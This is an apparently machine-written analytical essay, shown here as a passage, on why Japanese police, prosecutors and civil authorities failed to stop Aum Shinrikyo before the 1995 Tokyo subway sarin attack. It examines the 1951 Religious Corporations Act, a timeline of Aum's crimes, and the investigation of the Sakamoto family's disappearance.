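# Why Japanese authorities failed to stop Aum Shinrikyo before the 1995 sarin attack

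## Aum Shinrikyo and the authorities that could have acted

Aum Shinrikyo ("Aum Supreme Truth") was a Japanese religious group founded in Tokyo in 1984 by Shoko Asahara, a partially sighted acupuncturist and yoga teacher. Its members murdered a lawyer, his wife and their infant son in 1989. They released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto on 27 June 1994 and on five Tokyo subway trains on the morning of 20 March 1995. The group killed 27 people in all, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*. Police raided its main compound two days after the subway attack, more than five years after they first found a trace of Aum at the scene of a suspected crime. Yuji Nakamura, a lawyer for survivors and bereaved families, told ABC News that the attack "could have been prevented". Whether he is right depends on what each authority knew, what powers it had and how it used them.

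### From yoga class to armed movement

Asahara, born Chizuo Matsumoto, already had a minor criminal record. He was fined for assault in 1976 and for selling unlicensed medicines in 1982, according to the Tokyo District Court's 2004 judgment, published by Courts of Japan. His yoga group began with fifteen followers, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. In 1985 an occult magazine printed a photograph in which Asahara seemed to float, and people who wanted supernatural powers or enlightenment began to join. The next year he created a class of renunciates, members who broke with their families, gave the group everything they owned and lived communally. The group had twenty-odd renunciates in September 1986. By late 1988 it had between 100 and 200, alongside 3,000 to 4,000 lay members, according to the court.

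The group was first called Aum Shinsen no Kai, roughly "Aum Hermits' Society". Asahara renamed it Aum Shinrikyo in the summer of 1987, which led to the common error that Aum became a religious corporation that year. A religious corporation is a religious group with legal personality under Japan's Religious Corporations Act of 1951, which brings property rights and tax advantages. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *オウム真理教* (2022), the Aum chapter of its handbook on terrorism, dates the Tokyo government's certification (the official decision that a group meets the Act's requirements) to 25 August 1989 and the registration to 29 August. The US State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2020* shows how the confusion can arise, because it gives 1987 as the year Aum was established, though it correctly puts the legal status in 1989. For its first five years, until it was certified,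 Aum had none of the legal protection that people later blamed for official inaction.

Aum gained money and members quickly after that. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), by staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reported that Aum's net worth rose from under 430 million yen at certification to more than 100 billion yen (about $1 billion) six years later. Some of this came from donations, but Aum also ran businesses, including a company founded in January 1992 to sell computers and run restaurants. Estimates of membership vary widely. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *オウム真理教とは* ("What is Aum Shinrikyo?") gives about 11,400 members by March 1995, with 34 branches and halls in Japan and four abroad, while the Senate subcommittee put the worldwide total at 40,000 to 60,000. Most of the difference is probably due to Russia, where the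 Senate staff thought Aum had three times as many members as in Japan. The core membership was much smaller, with around 1,100 renunciates by 1995.

Many Aum followers lived in communes. Aum opened a headquarters at Fujinomiya, in Shizuoka Prefecture, in August 1988. In July 1989 it started building at Kamikuishiki, a village near Mount Fuji in Yamanashi Prefecture. This site became its main compound and housed its chemical plant. A third commune, at Namino in the southern prefecture of Kumamoto, led to a long fight with the villagers.

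Aum also deliberately recruited people with technical training. Asahara lectured at universities and told science students that Aum's teaching agreed with science. In 1991 the group's technical section built an airship, a hovercraft and walking robots to persuade such students that Aum had advanced technology. The court described these machines as passable only in outward appearance. A graduate researcher in organic chemistry and another in physics joined in this period. The senior ranks already included doctors and a lawyer. In June 1994 Aum reorganised itself into "ministries" modelled on the Japanese government, each headed by a senior follower under Asahara.

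### Poa, and the first killings

Aum justified murder with a teaching called poa. The word comes from Tibetan Buddhism, where it refers to helping a dead person's spirit towards a better rebirth, and Aum at first performed poa as a ritual for members and relatives who had died. Asahara extended it to the living. He taught that a person who does evil accumulates bad karma and will spend ages in hell. A spiritually advanced being could foresee this and kill the person before the evil was done, which would send the victim to a higher world and earn the killer merit. Aum held that anyone who obstructed it was by definition doing evil, so under this teaching killing opponents helped them.

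The Courts of Japan judgment quotes Asahara telling a seminar in January 1987 that killing on a guru's orders was a source of merit, though he added that the safe course was not to kill. The World Religions and Spirituality Project places the decisive change later, after two deaths. In the autumn of 1988 a follower, Terayuki Majima, began behaving strangely at the Fuji headquarters and died when senior members doused him with water. Asahara and the other leaders burned the body and chose not to tell the police, because publicity would have stopped the group's work. Shuji Taguchi, who had helped to dispose of the body, then wanted to leave. In February 1989 Asahara ordered his death and called it poa. The two accounts are compatible, since Asahara had voiced the idea by 1987 but Aum first acted on it when it had a crime to hide. On 24 September 1989 Asahara preached openly at a Tokyo hall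 that such a killing was "a fine poa". Six weeks later followers murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for members' parents, together with his wife and son.

Aum had already concealed five deaths, four of them murders, before the general election of February 1990, which accounts of the group often treat as its turning point. Asahara and 24 followers stood for the lower house of parliament, all of them lost, and Asahara blamed a conspiracy. The defeat does seem to have changed the scale of the violence. In April 1990 Asahara told some twenty senior followers that the world was past saving by gentler means and that they would spread botulinum, a bacterial poison, across it. An authority that waited for signs of a weapons programme would therefore have acted later than the first grounds for a murder inquiry allowed.

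The weapons programme went badly for years. In the spring of 1990, members sprayed bacterial cultures from trucks at several places in and around Tokyo, but killed no one because the cultures contained no toxic strain. Work on phosgene, a poison gas, petered out in 1991. Asahara revived the programme in late 1992. Members brought rifle parts back from Russia to copy. In the summer of 1993 they twice sprayed anthrax from the roof of an Aum building in Tokyo's Kameido district, producing only a stench. They also made sarin that year, and by the end of 1994 a plant for making it in bulk was almost complete. Some senior members seem not to have known how far the programme had gone, which limited what a defector could have told the police.

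### Who could have acted

Each of Japan's 47 prefectures has its own police force, which investigates crimes connected with its territory. The National Police Agency (NPA) coordinates and supervises these prefectural police but does not normally run investigations itself. To enter premises against the occupier's will, police need a judge's warrant for a compulsory search. They must name the place, the things they are looking for and a specific crime (the warrant offence), so a general belief that a group is dangerous is not enough.

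The Metropolitan Police Department (MPD), the largest and best equipped force in the country, polices Tokyo. Aum's activities also fell to the police of Kanagawa (the Sakamoto home in Yokohama), Shizuoka and Yamanashi (the two Fuji compounds), Nagano (Matsumoto), Kumamoto (Namino) and Osaka. Nobuyuki Kawai described the system from inside the National Police Agency (NPA) in *Effective Management of the Police and the Prosecution in Criminal Justice*. Public safety commissions oversee the police at the national and prefectural levels, but neither they nor elected governors may interfere in an individual case, and the prime minister cannot give the NPA direct orders. These limits are meant to keep the police politically neutral, but they also meant that no politician could simply have told the forces to treat Aum as a single case.

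Prosecutors had more freedom to act. They alone decide whether to bring charges, and they can investigate on their own initiative and issue general instructions to settle jurisdictional disputes between investigating bodies. Kawai adds that in practice their investigations mostly supplement those of the police.

The Public Security Intelligence Agency, a domestic intelligence service under the Ministry of Justice, watches organisations that may turn to political violence. Its officers could collect information but could not arrest anyone or force entry. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Public Security Examination Commission*, the Agency can apply for measures against a subversive organisation to that commission, which decides whether to impose them. The Agency first applied for such a measure against Aum in July 1996.

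Civil authorities held the remaining powers:

- The Tokyo Metropolitan Government decided on certification, and it had received many complaints from parents before it did so.
- Tax offices could examine the accounts of Aum's businesses, since the tax advantages of a religious corporation do not exempt its commercial profits altogether.
- Labour inspectors could enter workplaces. Families told a magazine in 1989 that Aum pressed members who could not pay their donations to borrow the money and work off the debt.
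- Building and land-use offices dealt with the compounds, where Aum repeatedly ignored planning rules.
- Child-welfare offices could take a neglected child into temporary care, and the same families said that Aum was keeping minors from their parents.

Each of these offices had a lawful reason to ask questions at an Aum site, in several cases from 1989, although none was likely to discover a nerve-gas plant by looking for one.

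In October 1990, fourteen months after certification, police arrested senior Aum members for violating the land-use law at Namino and searched Aum premises across the country. The Senate staff later wrote that certification gave Aum "de facto immunity" from oversight and prosecution. That may fairly describe how informants in Japan saw things, but the arrests and searches had shown that the immunity had limits.

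### Timeline, 1989 to 22 March 1995

The dates below mostly follow the Public Security Intelligence Agency handbook. Many of the responses come from *Aum Alone in Japan* (Kisala 1995), a chronology that Robert Kisala, a scholar of religion, compiled during the investigation. Two other documents fill gaps near the end. A study on the website of Japan's Cabinet Office describes the argument among police in January 1995. In *神 正三さんの手記*, 神, an MPD equipment officer, recalls that superiors ordered chemical protection suits after Matsumoto in case of a similar attack in Tokyo. The first 64 arrived on 18 March 1995, two days before the Tokyo sarin attack.

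| Date | Event | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| Feb 1989 | Aum members kill Shuji Taguchi, who wants to leave | None; Aum conceals the death |
| Mar–Aug 1989 | Aum applies for certification | Tokyo delays over complaints, then certifies Aum on 25 August |
| 4 Nov 1989 | Aum members murder the Sakamoto family | Police find an Aum badge in the home but arrest nobody |
| Apr–May 1990 | Aum sprays bacterial cultures in the Tokyo area | None; the cultures kill nobody |
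| Oct–Nov 1990 | Land dispute at Namino | Police arrest leaders and search Aum sites nationwide |
| Jun–Jul 1993 | Aum sprays anthrax at Kameido, Tokyo | Residents complain of a smell; no compulsory search |
| 27 Jun 1994 | Aum releases sarin in Matsumoto | Nagano police suspect a resident, Yoshiyuki Kono |
| Jul 1994 | Kamikuishiki villagers complain of foul smells | Investigators find traces of chemicals linked to sarin |
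| Aug 1994 | Namino and Aum settle their dispute | The village agrees to pay Aum 920 million yen to leave |
| Dec 1994–Jan 1995 | Aum attacks three people with the nerve agent VX; one dies | No arrests for these attacks before the subway attack |
| 1 Jan 1995 | The newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reports sarin traces at Kamikuishiki | Police disagree on whether to raid at once |
| 28 Feb 1995 | Aum abducts Kiyoshi Kariya, a member's brother, in Tokyo | Police open an inquiry and prepare raids |
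| 19 Mar 1995 | Police link Aum to an attempted kidnapping of a student | Osaka police arrest three members |
| 20 Mar 1995 | Aum releases sarin on the Tokyo subway | MPD officers enter Kasumigaseki station in the new suits |
| 22 Mar 1995 | Chemicals and a plant remain at Kamikuishiki | About 3,000 police raid 25 sites on warrants in the Kariya case |

### Counting the victims

Sources disagree about how many people died in the two sarin attacks, mainly because some victims died long afterwards. In Matsumoto the first count was seven, and The Japan Times' *Chronology of Aum developments* (2004) still gives that number. The eighth was Sumiko Kono, the wife of the man police suspected. She never regained consciousness and died in August 2008, according to the Nippon.com profile *Kōno Yoshiyuki*. Figures for the injured depend on who is counted. The Public Security Intelligence Agency gives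 about 140. Its Japanese page, *松本サリン事件*, bases that figure on payments under a relief law for Aum's victims, while its English page, *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, attributes it to criminal trial records. Totals of 500 or more probably include everyone who sought treatment.

Early reports put the death toll of the Tokyo attack at 12, and newspapers used that number for years, as in The Japan Times' *Aum's Hayashi loses final appeal* (2008). The figure of 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured counts the victims whom officials recognised when paying benefits under the relief law, up to March 2010. Sachiko Asakawa, whom the gas had left severely disabled, died on 10 March 2020, according to her brother Kazuo in 浅川 (2024), *浅川一雄さんの手記*. Hers was the fourteenth death, and the Jiji Press report *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (March 2026) accordingly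 gives 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured.

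## Certifying and supervising a religious corporation

The first decision any public authority had to make about Aum was whether to certify it as a religious corporation. The Tokyo government made that decision under an Act whose drafters wanted to keep officials away from religion, because officials had used earlier laws to control it.

### Religion and the state before 1951

Japan's 1889 constitution guaranteed freedom of religious belief only "within limits not prejudicial to peace and order" and where belief did not conflict with a subject's duties. The constitutional scholar Okudaira, in *Current Controversies on the Control of Religious Organizations in Japan*, points out that officials could set those limits by administrative order. Other freedoms, such as speech, were better protected because only parliament could restrict them.

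The Peace Preservation Law of 1925 gave the police a much stronger power by making it a crime to organise a group that rejected private property or wanted to overthrow the "national polity", meaning rule by the emperor. Parliament aimed the law at communists. According to Mullins, in *The Political and Legal Response to Aum-Related Violence in Japan*, the Special Police who enforced it turned to religious groups in the 1930s, once they had the communists under control. A revision in 1941 extended the law to religious ideas that showed disrespect for the imperial household and its shrines.

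Omoto, a new religion with Shinto roots and a large following, was the best-known victim. In December 1935 police raided its two centres near Kyoto and arrested its leader, Onisaburo Deguchi, and many followers for lèse-majesté and breaches of the Peace Preservation Law. The authorities demolished Omoto's shrines and halls the following year, before any court had reached a verdict. An appeal court acquitted the leaders of the Peace Preservation Law charges in 1942.

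The Religious Body Law of 1939 required any group that wanted legal personality to obtain a licence from the Ministry of Education, which examined the group's character, structure, personnel and property in detail. Many groups, including Christian churches, had to reorganise or merge to qualify. The law did not cover State Shinto, the official cult centred on the emperor, because the government held that it was not a religion, and everyone had to take part in its rites. Tsunesaburo Makiguchi, who founded the Buddhist movement that became Soka Gakkai, died in prison in 1944.

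Japan repealed both laws in 1945 under the Allied occupation. The ordinance that replaced the licence let any group become a religious corporation by registering in the proper form. Article 20 of the new constitution, in force from 1947, guaranteed freedom of religion to all and barred religious organisations from receiving privileges from the state or exercising political authority. The 1951 Act required an official to certify a group before it could register. The Act was therefore slightly stricter than the ordinance, but far looser than the 1939 licence.

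William Woodard, who worked on religious affairs for the occupation, later recalled that the Act's only purpose was to let religious groups obtain legal personality, and that Japanese officials took an extraordinarily long time to accept this. Bitter Winter, an advocacy outlet, quotes him in *Constitutional Issues in the Unification Church Dissolution Case*, an article opposing the dissolution of another group, but the Act's wording supports him. Article 85 barred officials and courts from using the Act to interfere in a group's faith, discipline or customs.

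### How certification worked

The two English versions of the Act differ on the powers that matter most here. *Religious Juridical Persons Law* (1951) is the text as first enacted. *Religious Corporations Act* (1951), a more recent government translation, includes the amendments of December 1995 and later. The original is the better guide to the law in 1989. Kisala (1996), in *Living in a Post-Aum World*, counts ten amendments before the 1995 one, but the legal scholar Iino, in *宗教法人法改正とその後の法状況*, calls the 1995 amendment the first substantive one.

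The decision belonged to the governor of the prefecture where the group had its main office. Under the original text, the procedure ran as follows:

1. The group drew up regulations covering its purpose, name, offices, officers, businesses, property and accounts.
2. At least one month before applying, it published a summary for believers and "other interested parties".
3. It sent the governor an application and two copies of the regulations. It also had to send evidence that it was a religious organisation, that it had published the summary and that the applicant could represent it, together with letters of acceptance from its future head and most of its other officers.
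4. The governor told the applicant in writing when the application had arrived and checked it against the three tests in Article 14.
5. Within three months of receiving the application, the governor either certified the group or refused with written reasons. Before refusing, the governor had to hear the applicant.
6. The group registered, and only then became a religious corporation.

Article 14 required the group to be a religious organisation, to have regulations that complied with the Act and other laws, and to have followed the founding procedure. The legality test applied to the written regulations, so a group that regularly broke the law could still pass it. Asahara's criminal record did not bar him from holding office, because Article 22 disqualified people with an outstanding prison sentence and the courts had only fined him.

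Okudaira slightly overstates the limits on officials in concluding that they had no discretion and could refuse only when they found formal illegalities in the documents. Article 14 also obliged the governor to refuse if the papers did not make clear whether the group met the tests, so weak evidence that a group was religious was a ground for refusal. But the Act defined a religious organisation by its main activities, which were spreading teachings, holding ceremonies and training believers, and Aum did all three.

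Some much older bodies had more to fear from a strict reading of the definition. Kenji Okamoto, head of administration at the central organisation of Shinto shrines, told parliament in 1995 that shrines would struggle to qualify if officials applied it literally, because Shinto had no doctrine to spread (testimony reprinted in Kisala).

### The 1989 dispute

Aum applied for certification as a religious corporation at the beginning of March 1989, a few weeks after the concealed murder of Shuji Taguchi. The Tokyo government knew that many people objected to the group. Okudaira describes what happened next in a footnote citing a November 1995 newspaper report.

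Tokyo's government first refused to receive the application, citing illegalities in the documents. Aum followers demonstrated outside its buildings and accused the governor of having a negative attitude towards them. The governor eventually received the application but put off deciding in order to consider citizens' complaints. In early June Aum sued, arguing that the delay was groundless. The government certified the group on 25 August.

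It is unclear whether Tokyo broke the three-month limit, because Okudaira does not give the date of receipt. If the governor received the application before late May, the decision was late. Aum sued about three months after it first tried to file, so it may have been counting from March. The Act did not provide for declining to receive an application. A governor who found the documents defective was supposed to hear the applicant and refuse in writing, and the applicant could then go to court. By declining to receive the papers, Tokyo delayed the start of the three months and avoided a formal refusal that it would have had to defend.

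The complaints had no formal place in the procedure, because the Act required founders to notify interested parties but gave those parties no right to object. This was probably deliberate, since the same Act required a corporation to invite and consider opinions before dissolving itself, and to invite objections from its creditors before merging. The families' grievances were potentially matters for the police, the civil courts or child-welfare offices, but they were relevant to certification only if they showed that Aum was not really a religious organisation.

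Tokyo could have formally refused to certify Aum on the ground that its application left its religious character in doubt. It would probably have lost in court, because Aum plainly taught a doctrine and trained believers. A more promising course, which the Religious Corporations Act did not prevent, was to certify Aum and pass the complaints to authorities with the power to investigate them.

After certifying a group, the governor of Tokyo still had a year to withdraw certification under Article 80 if it became clear that the group was not a religious organisation. Anyone could submit evidence. The Sakamoto family disappeared less than three months into that year, but even proof that Aum had killed them might not have met this condition, because a religious organisation can commit murder. The Act instead gave the courts the power to dissolve a corporation for serious crime.

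### What the status gave Aum

Certification allowed Aum to register as a legal person that could own land and buildings in its own name. Aum could also run businesses, as long as they did not conflict with its purposes and the profits went to the corporation or to related religious or welfare work. It owed no property tax on land and buildings it used mainly for religion.

Religious corporations paid tax on business profits at a lower rate than ordinary companies. Mullins gives the rates in the mid-1990s as 27 per cent and 37 per cent. A religious corporation could also donate up to 30 per cent of its business income, tax-free, to its own religious work. On a profit of 100 yen, a company would pay 37 yen in tax, while a religious corporation could donate 30 yen and pay 27 per cent of the remaining 70, or about 19 yen.

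Donations from followers, including their savings, were also tax-free, with or without the governor's certification. Mullins cites an observation by Masaki Kito, a lawyer who wanted tighter control of religious groups, that donations to an unincorporated group would be untaxed too.

| Matter | Aum before certification | Aum as a religious corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Worship, teaching and recruitment | Free under Article 20 | No change |
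| Land and buildings | Held in the names of individuals or companies | Held in Aum's own name |
| Business profits | Taxed at ordinary rates | Taxed at a lower rate |
| Donations | Untaxed | Untaxed |
| Property used for worship | Subject to property tax | Exempt from property tax |
| Private creditors | Could seize property to recover debts | Generally could not seize registered worship buildings |
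| Searches and arrests | Possible with a judge's warrant | No change |

Article 83's protection from creditors had exceptions for mortgages and bankruptcy. Legal personality also made a religious corporation liable, under Article 11, to compensate people whom its representatives harmed while carrying out their duties.

Religious corporation status was valuable to Aum but not essential. If Tokyo had refused to certify it, Aum would have paid more tax on its property and business profits, and it would have had to hold its land through individuals or companies. It could still have taught, recruited, collected donations and run communes.

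Certification may even have made Aum more dangerous by giving it a legal status to protect. Mullins reports Kiyokazu Torii's argument, made in a law journal, that Asahara and his associates used violence to stop the authorities learning things that could make Aum lose that status. This fits the murder of Taguchi, who knew about a concealed death and wanted to leave Aum shortly before it applied for certification. The argument is much harder to reconcile with Aum's attempts to spread botulinum in 1990, which could only have put its status at risk.

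### What supervisors could demand before 1995

After Aum registered, the governor of Tokyo remained responsible for it, even though its main compounds were in Shizuoka and Yamanashi. The Ministry of Education supervised only umbrella corporations with member corporations in other prefectures.

The governor had very little access to information. Under Article 25, a religious corporation had to draw up an inventory of its property every year and keep it at its office, along with a list of officers, minutes and papers about its businesses. It did not have to send these documents to anyone. The head of a corporation that failed to keep them, or falsified them, faced a civil fine of up to 10,000 yen, or roughly $100. The Act gave the governor no power to demand the accounts, question officers or enter buildings.

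The governor had no right to see a religious corporation's books, which made the governor's other powers hard to use. Under Article 79, the governor could suspend a corporation's business for up to a year if the corporation was misusing the profits, after consulting a national council on religious corporations. But the best evidence of misuse would normally be in the books. A governor who suspected Aum had to rely on complaints, newspapers or information from other authorities.

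The 1995 amendments required religious corporations to file accounts and allowed officials to question their officers. But officials still needed the corporation's consent to enter a building, and they could not use the power to question for criminal investigation. Under the same rules in 1989, Tokyo would have had more information about Aum's finances but could not have inspected a chemical plant against Aum's wishes.

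The strongest measure was a dissolution order. Under Article 81, a court could dissolve a corporation that had clearly broken the law and done considerable harm to public welfare, or that had departed considerably from the purpose of a religious organisation. The governor, a public prosecutor or an interested party could apply for the order, or the court could act on its own initiative. The standard of proof was high, and an appeal suspended the order.

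According to Okudaira, nobody had invoked these grounds before the Aum case. Courts had dissolved a few religious bodies, but only for inactivity, such as failing to replace a lost place of worship. Anyone seeking dissolution in 1989 or 1990 would have had to persuade a court to use an untried power. They would also have needed evidence of serious crime that only the police were likely to obtain, so dissolution could hardly have replaced a criminal investigation.

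A dissolution order would not have closed the compounds by itself. Mullins explains that after a court issued one in October 1995, members were still free to practise their religion and run businesses, but without the tax advantages, although the Moscow Times' *Judge Rules To Deny Sect Status* described the order as the first formal step to outlaw Aum. The order did lead to the liquidation of the corporation's property, so an earlier one could have disrupted the group badly, but the members and their technical skills would have remained.

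### Did the law protect Aum from the police?

Under Article 86 of the Act, the authorities could still apply other laws to a religious organisation that had acted against public welfare. Murder, abduction and illegal confinement remained crimes, and planning, labour and tax law continued to apply. The Act therefore did not give Aum the "de facto immunity" that US Senate staff described.

The constitution did not place religious activity beyond the law. In 1963 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a religious healer whose ritual had killed a mentally ill person, holding that freedom of religion did not cover such an act. According to figures Mullins cites, tax officials examined the records of 1,154 religious organisations in 1987, two years before Aum's certification, and found that 649 had under-reported their income. These groups had to pay more than 800 million yen in additional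 tax.

Article 84 came closest to protecting religious corporations from investigation. It required officials who taxed or inspected these corporations to take special care to respect their religious characteristics and customs and not to interfere with freedom of faith. The article governed how officials carried out an investigation and gave a corporation no right to refuse one, though a cautious official might read it as a warning to stay away.

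The warrant requirement constrained the police, but it applied equally to companies and private homes, and certification did not make it stricter. Police had obtained a warrant in October 1990, when Aum was already a religious corporation.

Legal protection limits what officials may do to a group, while official reluctance is their failure to use powers they already have, for fear of criticism, litigation or error. The distinction matters for reform because parliament can remove a legal protection by changing the law, but officials who are afraid to use their existing powers may be just as afraid to use new ones.

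The Religious Corporations Act prevented the Tokyo government from rejecting Aum's application on the basis of parents' complaints and, after certification, from demanding its accounts. The Act placed no comparable limits on the police, so if they held back because Aum was a religious corporation, they were reluctant to act rather than legally barred.

Officials who hold back for fear of litigation are obeying the law if a court would rule against them, but they are being reluctant if they would probably win and just want to avoid the trouble. Tokyo's decision to certify Aum in August 1989 looks more like obedience, since the governor had no strong ground for refusal. Officials had earlier stretched the procedure to delay certification, which was closer to the opposite of reluctance.

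The dispute may nevertheless have made other authorities more cautious. Aum had shown that it would demonstrate and sue, and that Tokyo would eventually give way. The dispute alone does not show whether this affected the police.

The evidence of reluctance among politicians is clearer. In 1958 a government advisory council recommended changes to the certification system. Okudaira writes that every religious group except the central Shinto organisation opposed them, and the proposal failed. Soka Gakkai, which was becoming Japan's largest religious corporation, founded its own political party in 1964. According to Mullins, few politicians were willing to press for a revision of the Act before the subway attack. But this is evidence of reluctance to change the law, not to enforce it.

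### Arguments over the 1951 restraint

Supporters of the original Act relied mainly on Japan's history. The ministry that licensed religious groups in 1939 had examined their character and personnel, and the Special Police had used an anti-communist law against believers. Supporters argued that a power to judge which religions were acceptable could be misused again. When the government proposed the 1995 amendments, most people active in religious groups opposed them, fearing a return to state management of religion. The Religion in Modern Asia Newsletter reported that groups persecuted before the war held this view especially strongly.

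Supporters also argued that the state already had the powers it needed. In October 1995 a Catholic commission and the National Council of Churches said in a joint statement, which Kisala reprints, that the Penal Code and Articles 81 and 86 were enough to deal with Aum. An article in a Catholic newspaper, also in Kisala's collection, added that new disclosure requirements would regulate ordinary religious bodies far more than they would control groups like Aum.

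*Major Legislation*, a survey of the statutes of 1995 in Waseda University's bulletin of comparative law, reached a similar conclusion from outside the churches. It called it "quite doubtful" that Aum's crimes arose from defects in the Act, noting that the Act was not a criminal law and that officials could hardly have used it to deter crimes nobody had foreseen. This argument is persuasive about nerve gas, but less so about the problems families were already complaining of in 1989, which officials did not have to foresee.

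Critics of this restraint objected mainly to financial abuses. Between 1987 and 1994, lawyers in Tokyo and consumer centres across Japan received 16,575 complaints about financial exploitation and misleading fundraising by religious organisations, with claims totalling more than 6 billion yen. Kito thought about twenty groups accounted for most of the complaints, and he and other critics argued that the Act gave such groups no incentive to restrain themselves. Mullins was suspicious of the politicians behind the 1995 amendments, many of whom wanted to weaken Soka Gakkai, but he did not find the changes unreasonable. Religious corporations received tax advantages because the law presumed that they served the public good, and he thought it fair to expect some accountability in return.

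The history of repression is a weaker argument against requiring accounts than against requiring a licence, because a religious group can be required to file accounts without anyone judging its doctrine. Accurate accounts from Aum would have shown its net worth rising more than two-hundredfold in six years, if the Senate staff's figures are right. But Aum could have falsified its accounts or moved transactions into its separate companies. Officials would also have had to notice Aum among the around 180,000 religious corporations Japan had in the mid-1990s, and unusual wealth was not an obvious sign of danger.

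## Investigating the disappearance of the Sakamoto family

At about 3 a.m. on 4 November 1989, ten weeks after Tokyo certified Aum, six senior members of the group entered a flat in Yokohama and killed the 33-year-old lawyer Tsutsumi Sakamoto, his wife Satoko and their 14-month-old son Tatsuhiko. Some accounts date the crime a day earlier or later, but the Kanagawa police's leaflet *オウム真理教について* gives 4 November. The Kanagawa force was in charge of the case. Aum was the obvious suspect, but almost six years passed before anyone found the bodies.

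### Sakamoto's case against Aum

Sakamoto worked at the Yokohama Law Office, where he represented families trying to get their children back from Aum. He also represented more than twenty former members, according to a 1995 article by the journalist Andrew Marshall quoted in *Could the Aum Supreme Truth's deadly attack on the Tokyo subway have been averted?* (Schreiber, 2026). One of these former members had paid a million yen for a vial of Asahara's blood, which Aum used in an initiation.

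Shuichi Kojima, a colleague at Sakamoto's office, said in *30 Years After Sarin Attack* (Ishihama, 2025) that Sakamoto accepted Aum's freedom of religion but did not think any religion was free to make people unhappy. Sakamoto met Aum's leaders and intended to expose their illegal activities, including pressing followers to donate everything they owned. He was also preparing a lawsuit to return members to their families, according to Shizue Takahashi, whose husband died in the subway attack.

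Aum was fighting the press at the same time. *宗教と報道に関する一考察* (Murakami et al., 2019), a study of religion and journalism based on interviews with 110 reporters, describes how Aum dealt with the broadcaster TV Asahi. On 11 October an afternoon programme interviewed a father who wanted his under-age son back. Aum had promised that the son would not appear, but it smuggled him into the studio dressed as a woman, where he sided with Asahara on air. A week later a former member described the blood initiation. Aum found his hiding place and made him sign a retraction. Its lawyer, Yoshinobu Aoyama, accused the broadcaster of religious persecution, and on 31 October TV Asahi gave Asahara 17 minutes to make his case.

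According to Crime Library, a popular true-crime website, Aoyama also led a delegation to Sakamoto's office on 31 October and cited a "scientific study" in defence of the initiation. Crime Library reports that Aum had distributed leaflets attacking Sakamoto and that he had received threatening telephone calls. Detectives could have learned of this quarrel from his colleagues on the first day.

### The TBS tape

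Another broadcaster, TBS, had recorded an interview in which Sakamoto criticised Aum. On 26 October 1989, nine days before the murders, its staff showed the recording to senior Aum members without telling Sakamoto. TBS then cancelled the broadcast. Kiyohide Hayakawa, who watched the recording and took notes, later took part in the murders.

TBS did not disclose this when the family disappeared. It reported the discovery of an Aum badge and showed people handing out appeals for information, according to the blog post *TBS Violation of Media Ethics* (2007). It also interviewed Asahara but did not ask him whether Aum was involved.

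A rival network, drawing on testimony from Aum members, reported in October 1995 that TBS had shown the interview to the group. TBS denied this, and denied it again on 11 and 19 March 1996 after an internal investigation. One of its directors also initially denied it to parliament. In early April, TBS president Hirozo Isozaki admitted to parliament that senior Aum members had seen the interview, and he announced his resignation the following week, according to the South China Morning Post's *Isozaki resigns over cult*. TBS also dismissed two employees.

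Prosecutors alleged that Asahara ordered the murder after learning of the interview. The interview may have affected the timing, but Aum already had a motive, because Sakamoto was preparing to sue and had put his objections to its leaders in person. TBS more clearly harmed the investigation by staying silent. The network knew which Aum leaders had watched Sakamoto accuse them shortly before he vanished, and could have given the police a short list of people to interview, including one of the killers.

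### The flat and the badge

Kojima went to the flat after Sakamoto failed to appear at the office and missed a meeting. There were dirty dishes in the sink, and Sakamoto's glasses, his wallet and the baby carrier were still there. Crime Library's *FALSE PROPHET* adds that bedding was missing. It would be odd for a family suddenly fleeing debts or threats to take bedding and leave a wallet.

On 8 November Sakamoto's mother, Sachiyo, telephoned Kojima to say she had found a pin badge in the flat, with a design like a dancing figure. Kojima searched Sakamoto's belongings at the office and found an Aum pamphlet with the same symbol. From then on he was convinced that Aum was responsible.

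The badge was important evidence, but it did not prove that Aum members had attacked the family, because a former Aum member among Sakamoto's clients could have given it to him. Its discovery by relatives four days after the family vanished also reflects badly on the police. Either officers had missed it in an earlier search, or relatives were handling objects at a possible crime scene that police had not yet searched.

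The police publicly treated the case as a disappearance, and the press at first referred to Aum only as a "new religious group". The police did search for the family, in what Marshall called one of Japan's biggest manhunts, but distributing photographs and following up sightings would not produce much evidence against the family's abductors. *FALSE PROPHET* claims that officers seemed uninterested and backed away from the suggestion that Aum was involved, but it is a weak source for what detectives privately thought.

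Aum denied everything and invited journalists to its headquarters near Mount Fuji. One reporter told Murakami and colleagues that Asahara smirked as he asked whether the journalists had found proof that he killed Sakamoto, while the killers stayed out of view of the cameras. Later that month Asahara took a group of followers to West Germany and held a press conference there. The police would have needed grounds for an arrest to stop them from leaving. The earliest police interview with one of the killers that court testimony dates took place in September 1990, ten months after the murders.

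### What an abduction inquiry would have done

Detectives who suspect an abduction have to assume that the victims may still be alive and that evidence is disappearing. In this case a standard inquiry would have taken most of the following steps within a week:

- Close the flat to relatives and colleagues, and examine it for fingerprints, blood and signs of a struggle.
- Ask neighbours about noises and unfamiliar vehicles over the holiday weekend, since anyone removing three people would have needed transport.
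- Ask Sakamoto's colleagues and clients who had threatened him, and interview Aoyama and the rest of his delegation separately about their movements.
- Find out which Aum members received badges of that type and whether any of them had lost one.
- Ask every broadcaster and magazine that had dealt with Sakamoto how Aum had reacted, which would have obliged TBS either to disclose the showing or to mislead the police.
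- Apply for a warrant to search particular vehicles and premises, with abduction or illegal confinement as the warrant offence.

The police needed a judge's approval only for the last step and for any compulsory search the other steps required. None of the steps required the police to form a view of Aum's religion.

The Kanagawa police may have taken some of these steps, but they later acknowledged mistakes in the initial investigation. A faster investigation could not have saved the Sakamotos, who had died in the flat, but it might have preserved evidence. The killers burned the bedding, threw their tools into the sea and buried the three bodies separately in the mountains of Niigata, Toyama and Nagano prefectures.

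### Relations with the law office

Critics have long suggested that the Kanagawa police were slow because they disliked the Yokohama Law Office. The critics say its lawyers had a history of opposing the force, including over the tapping of a Communist Party official's telephone in the 1980s.

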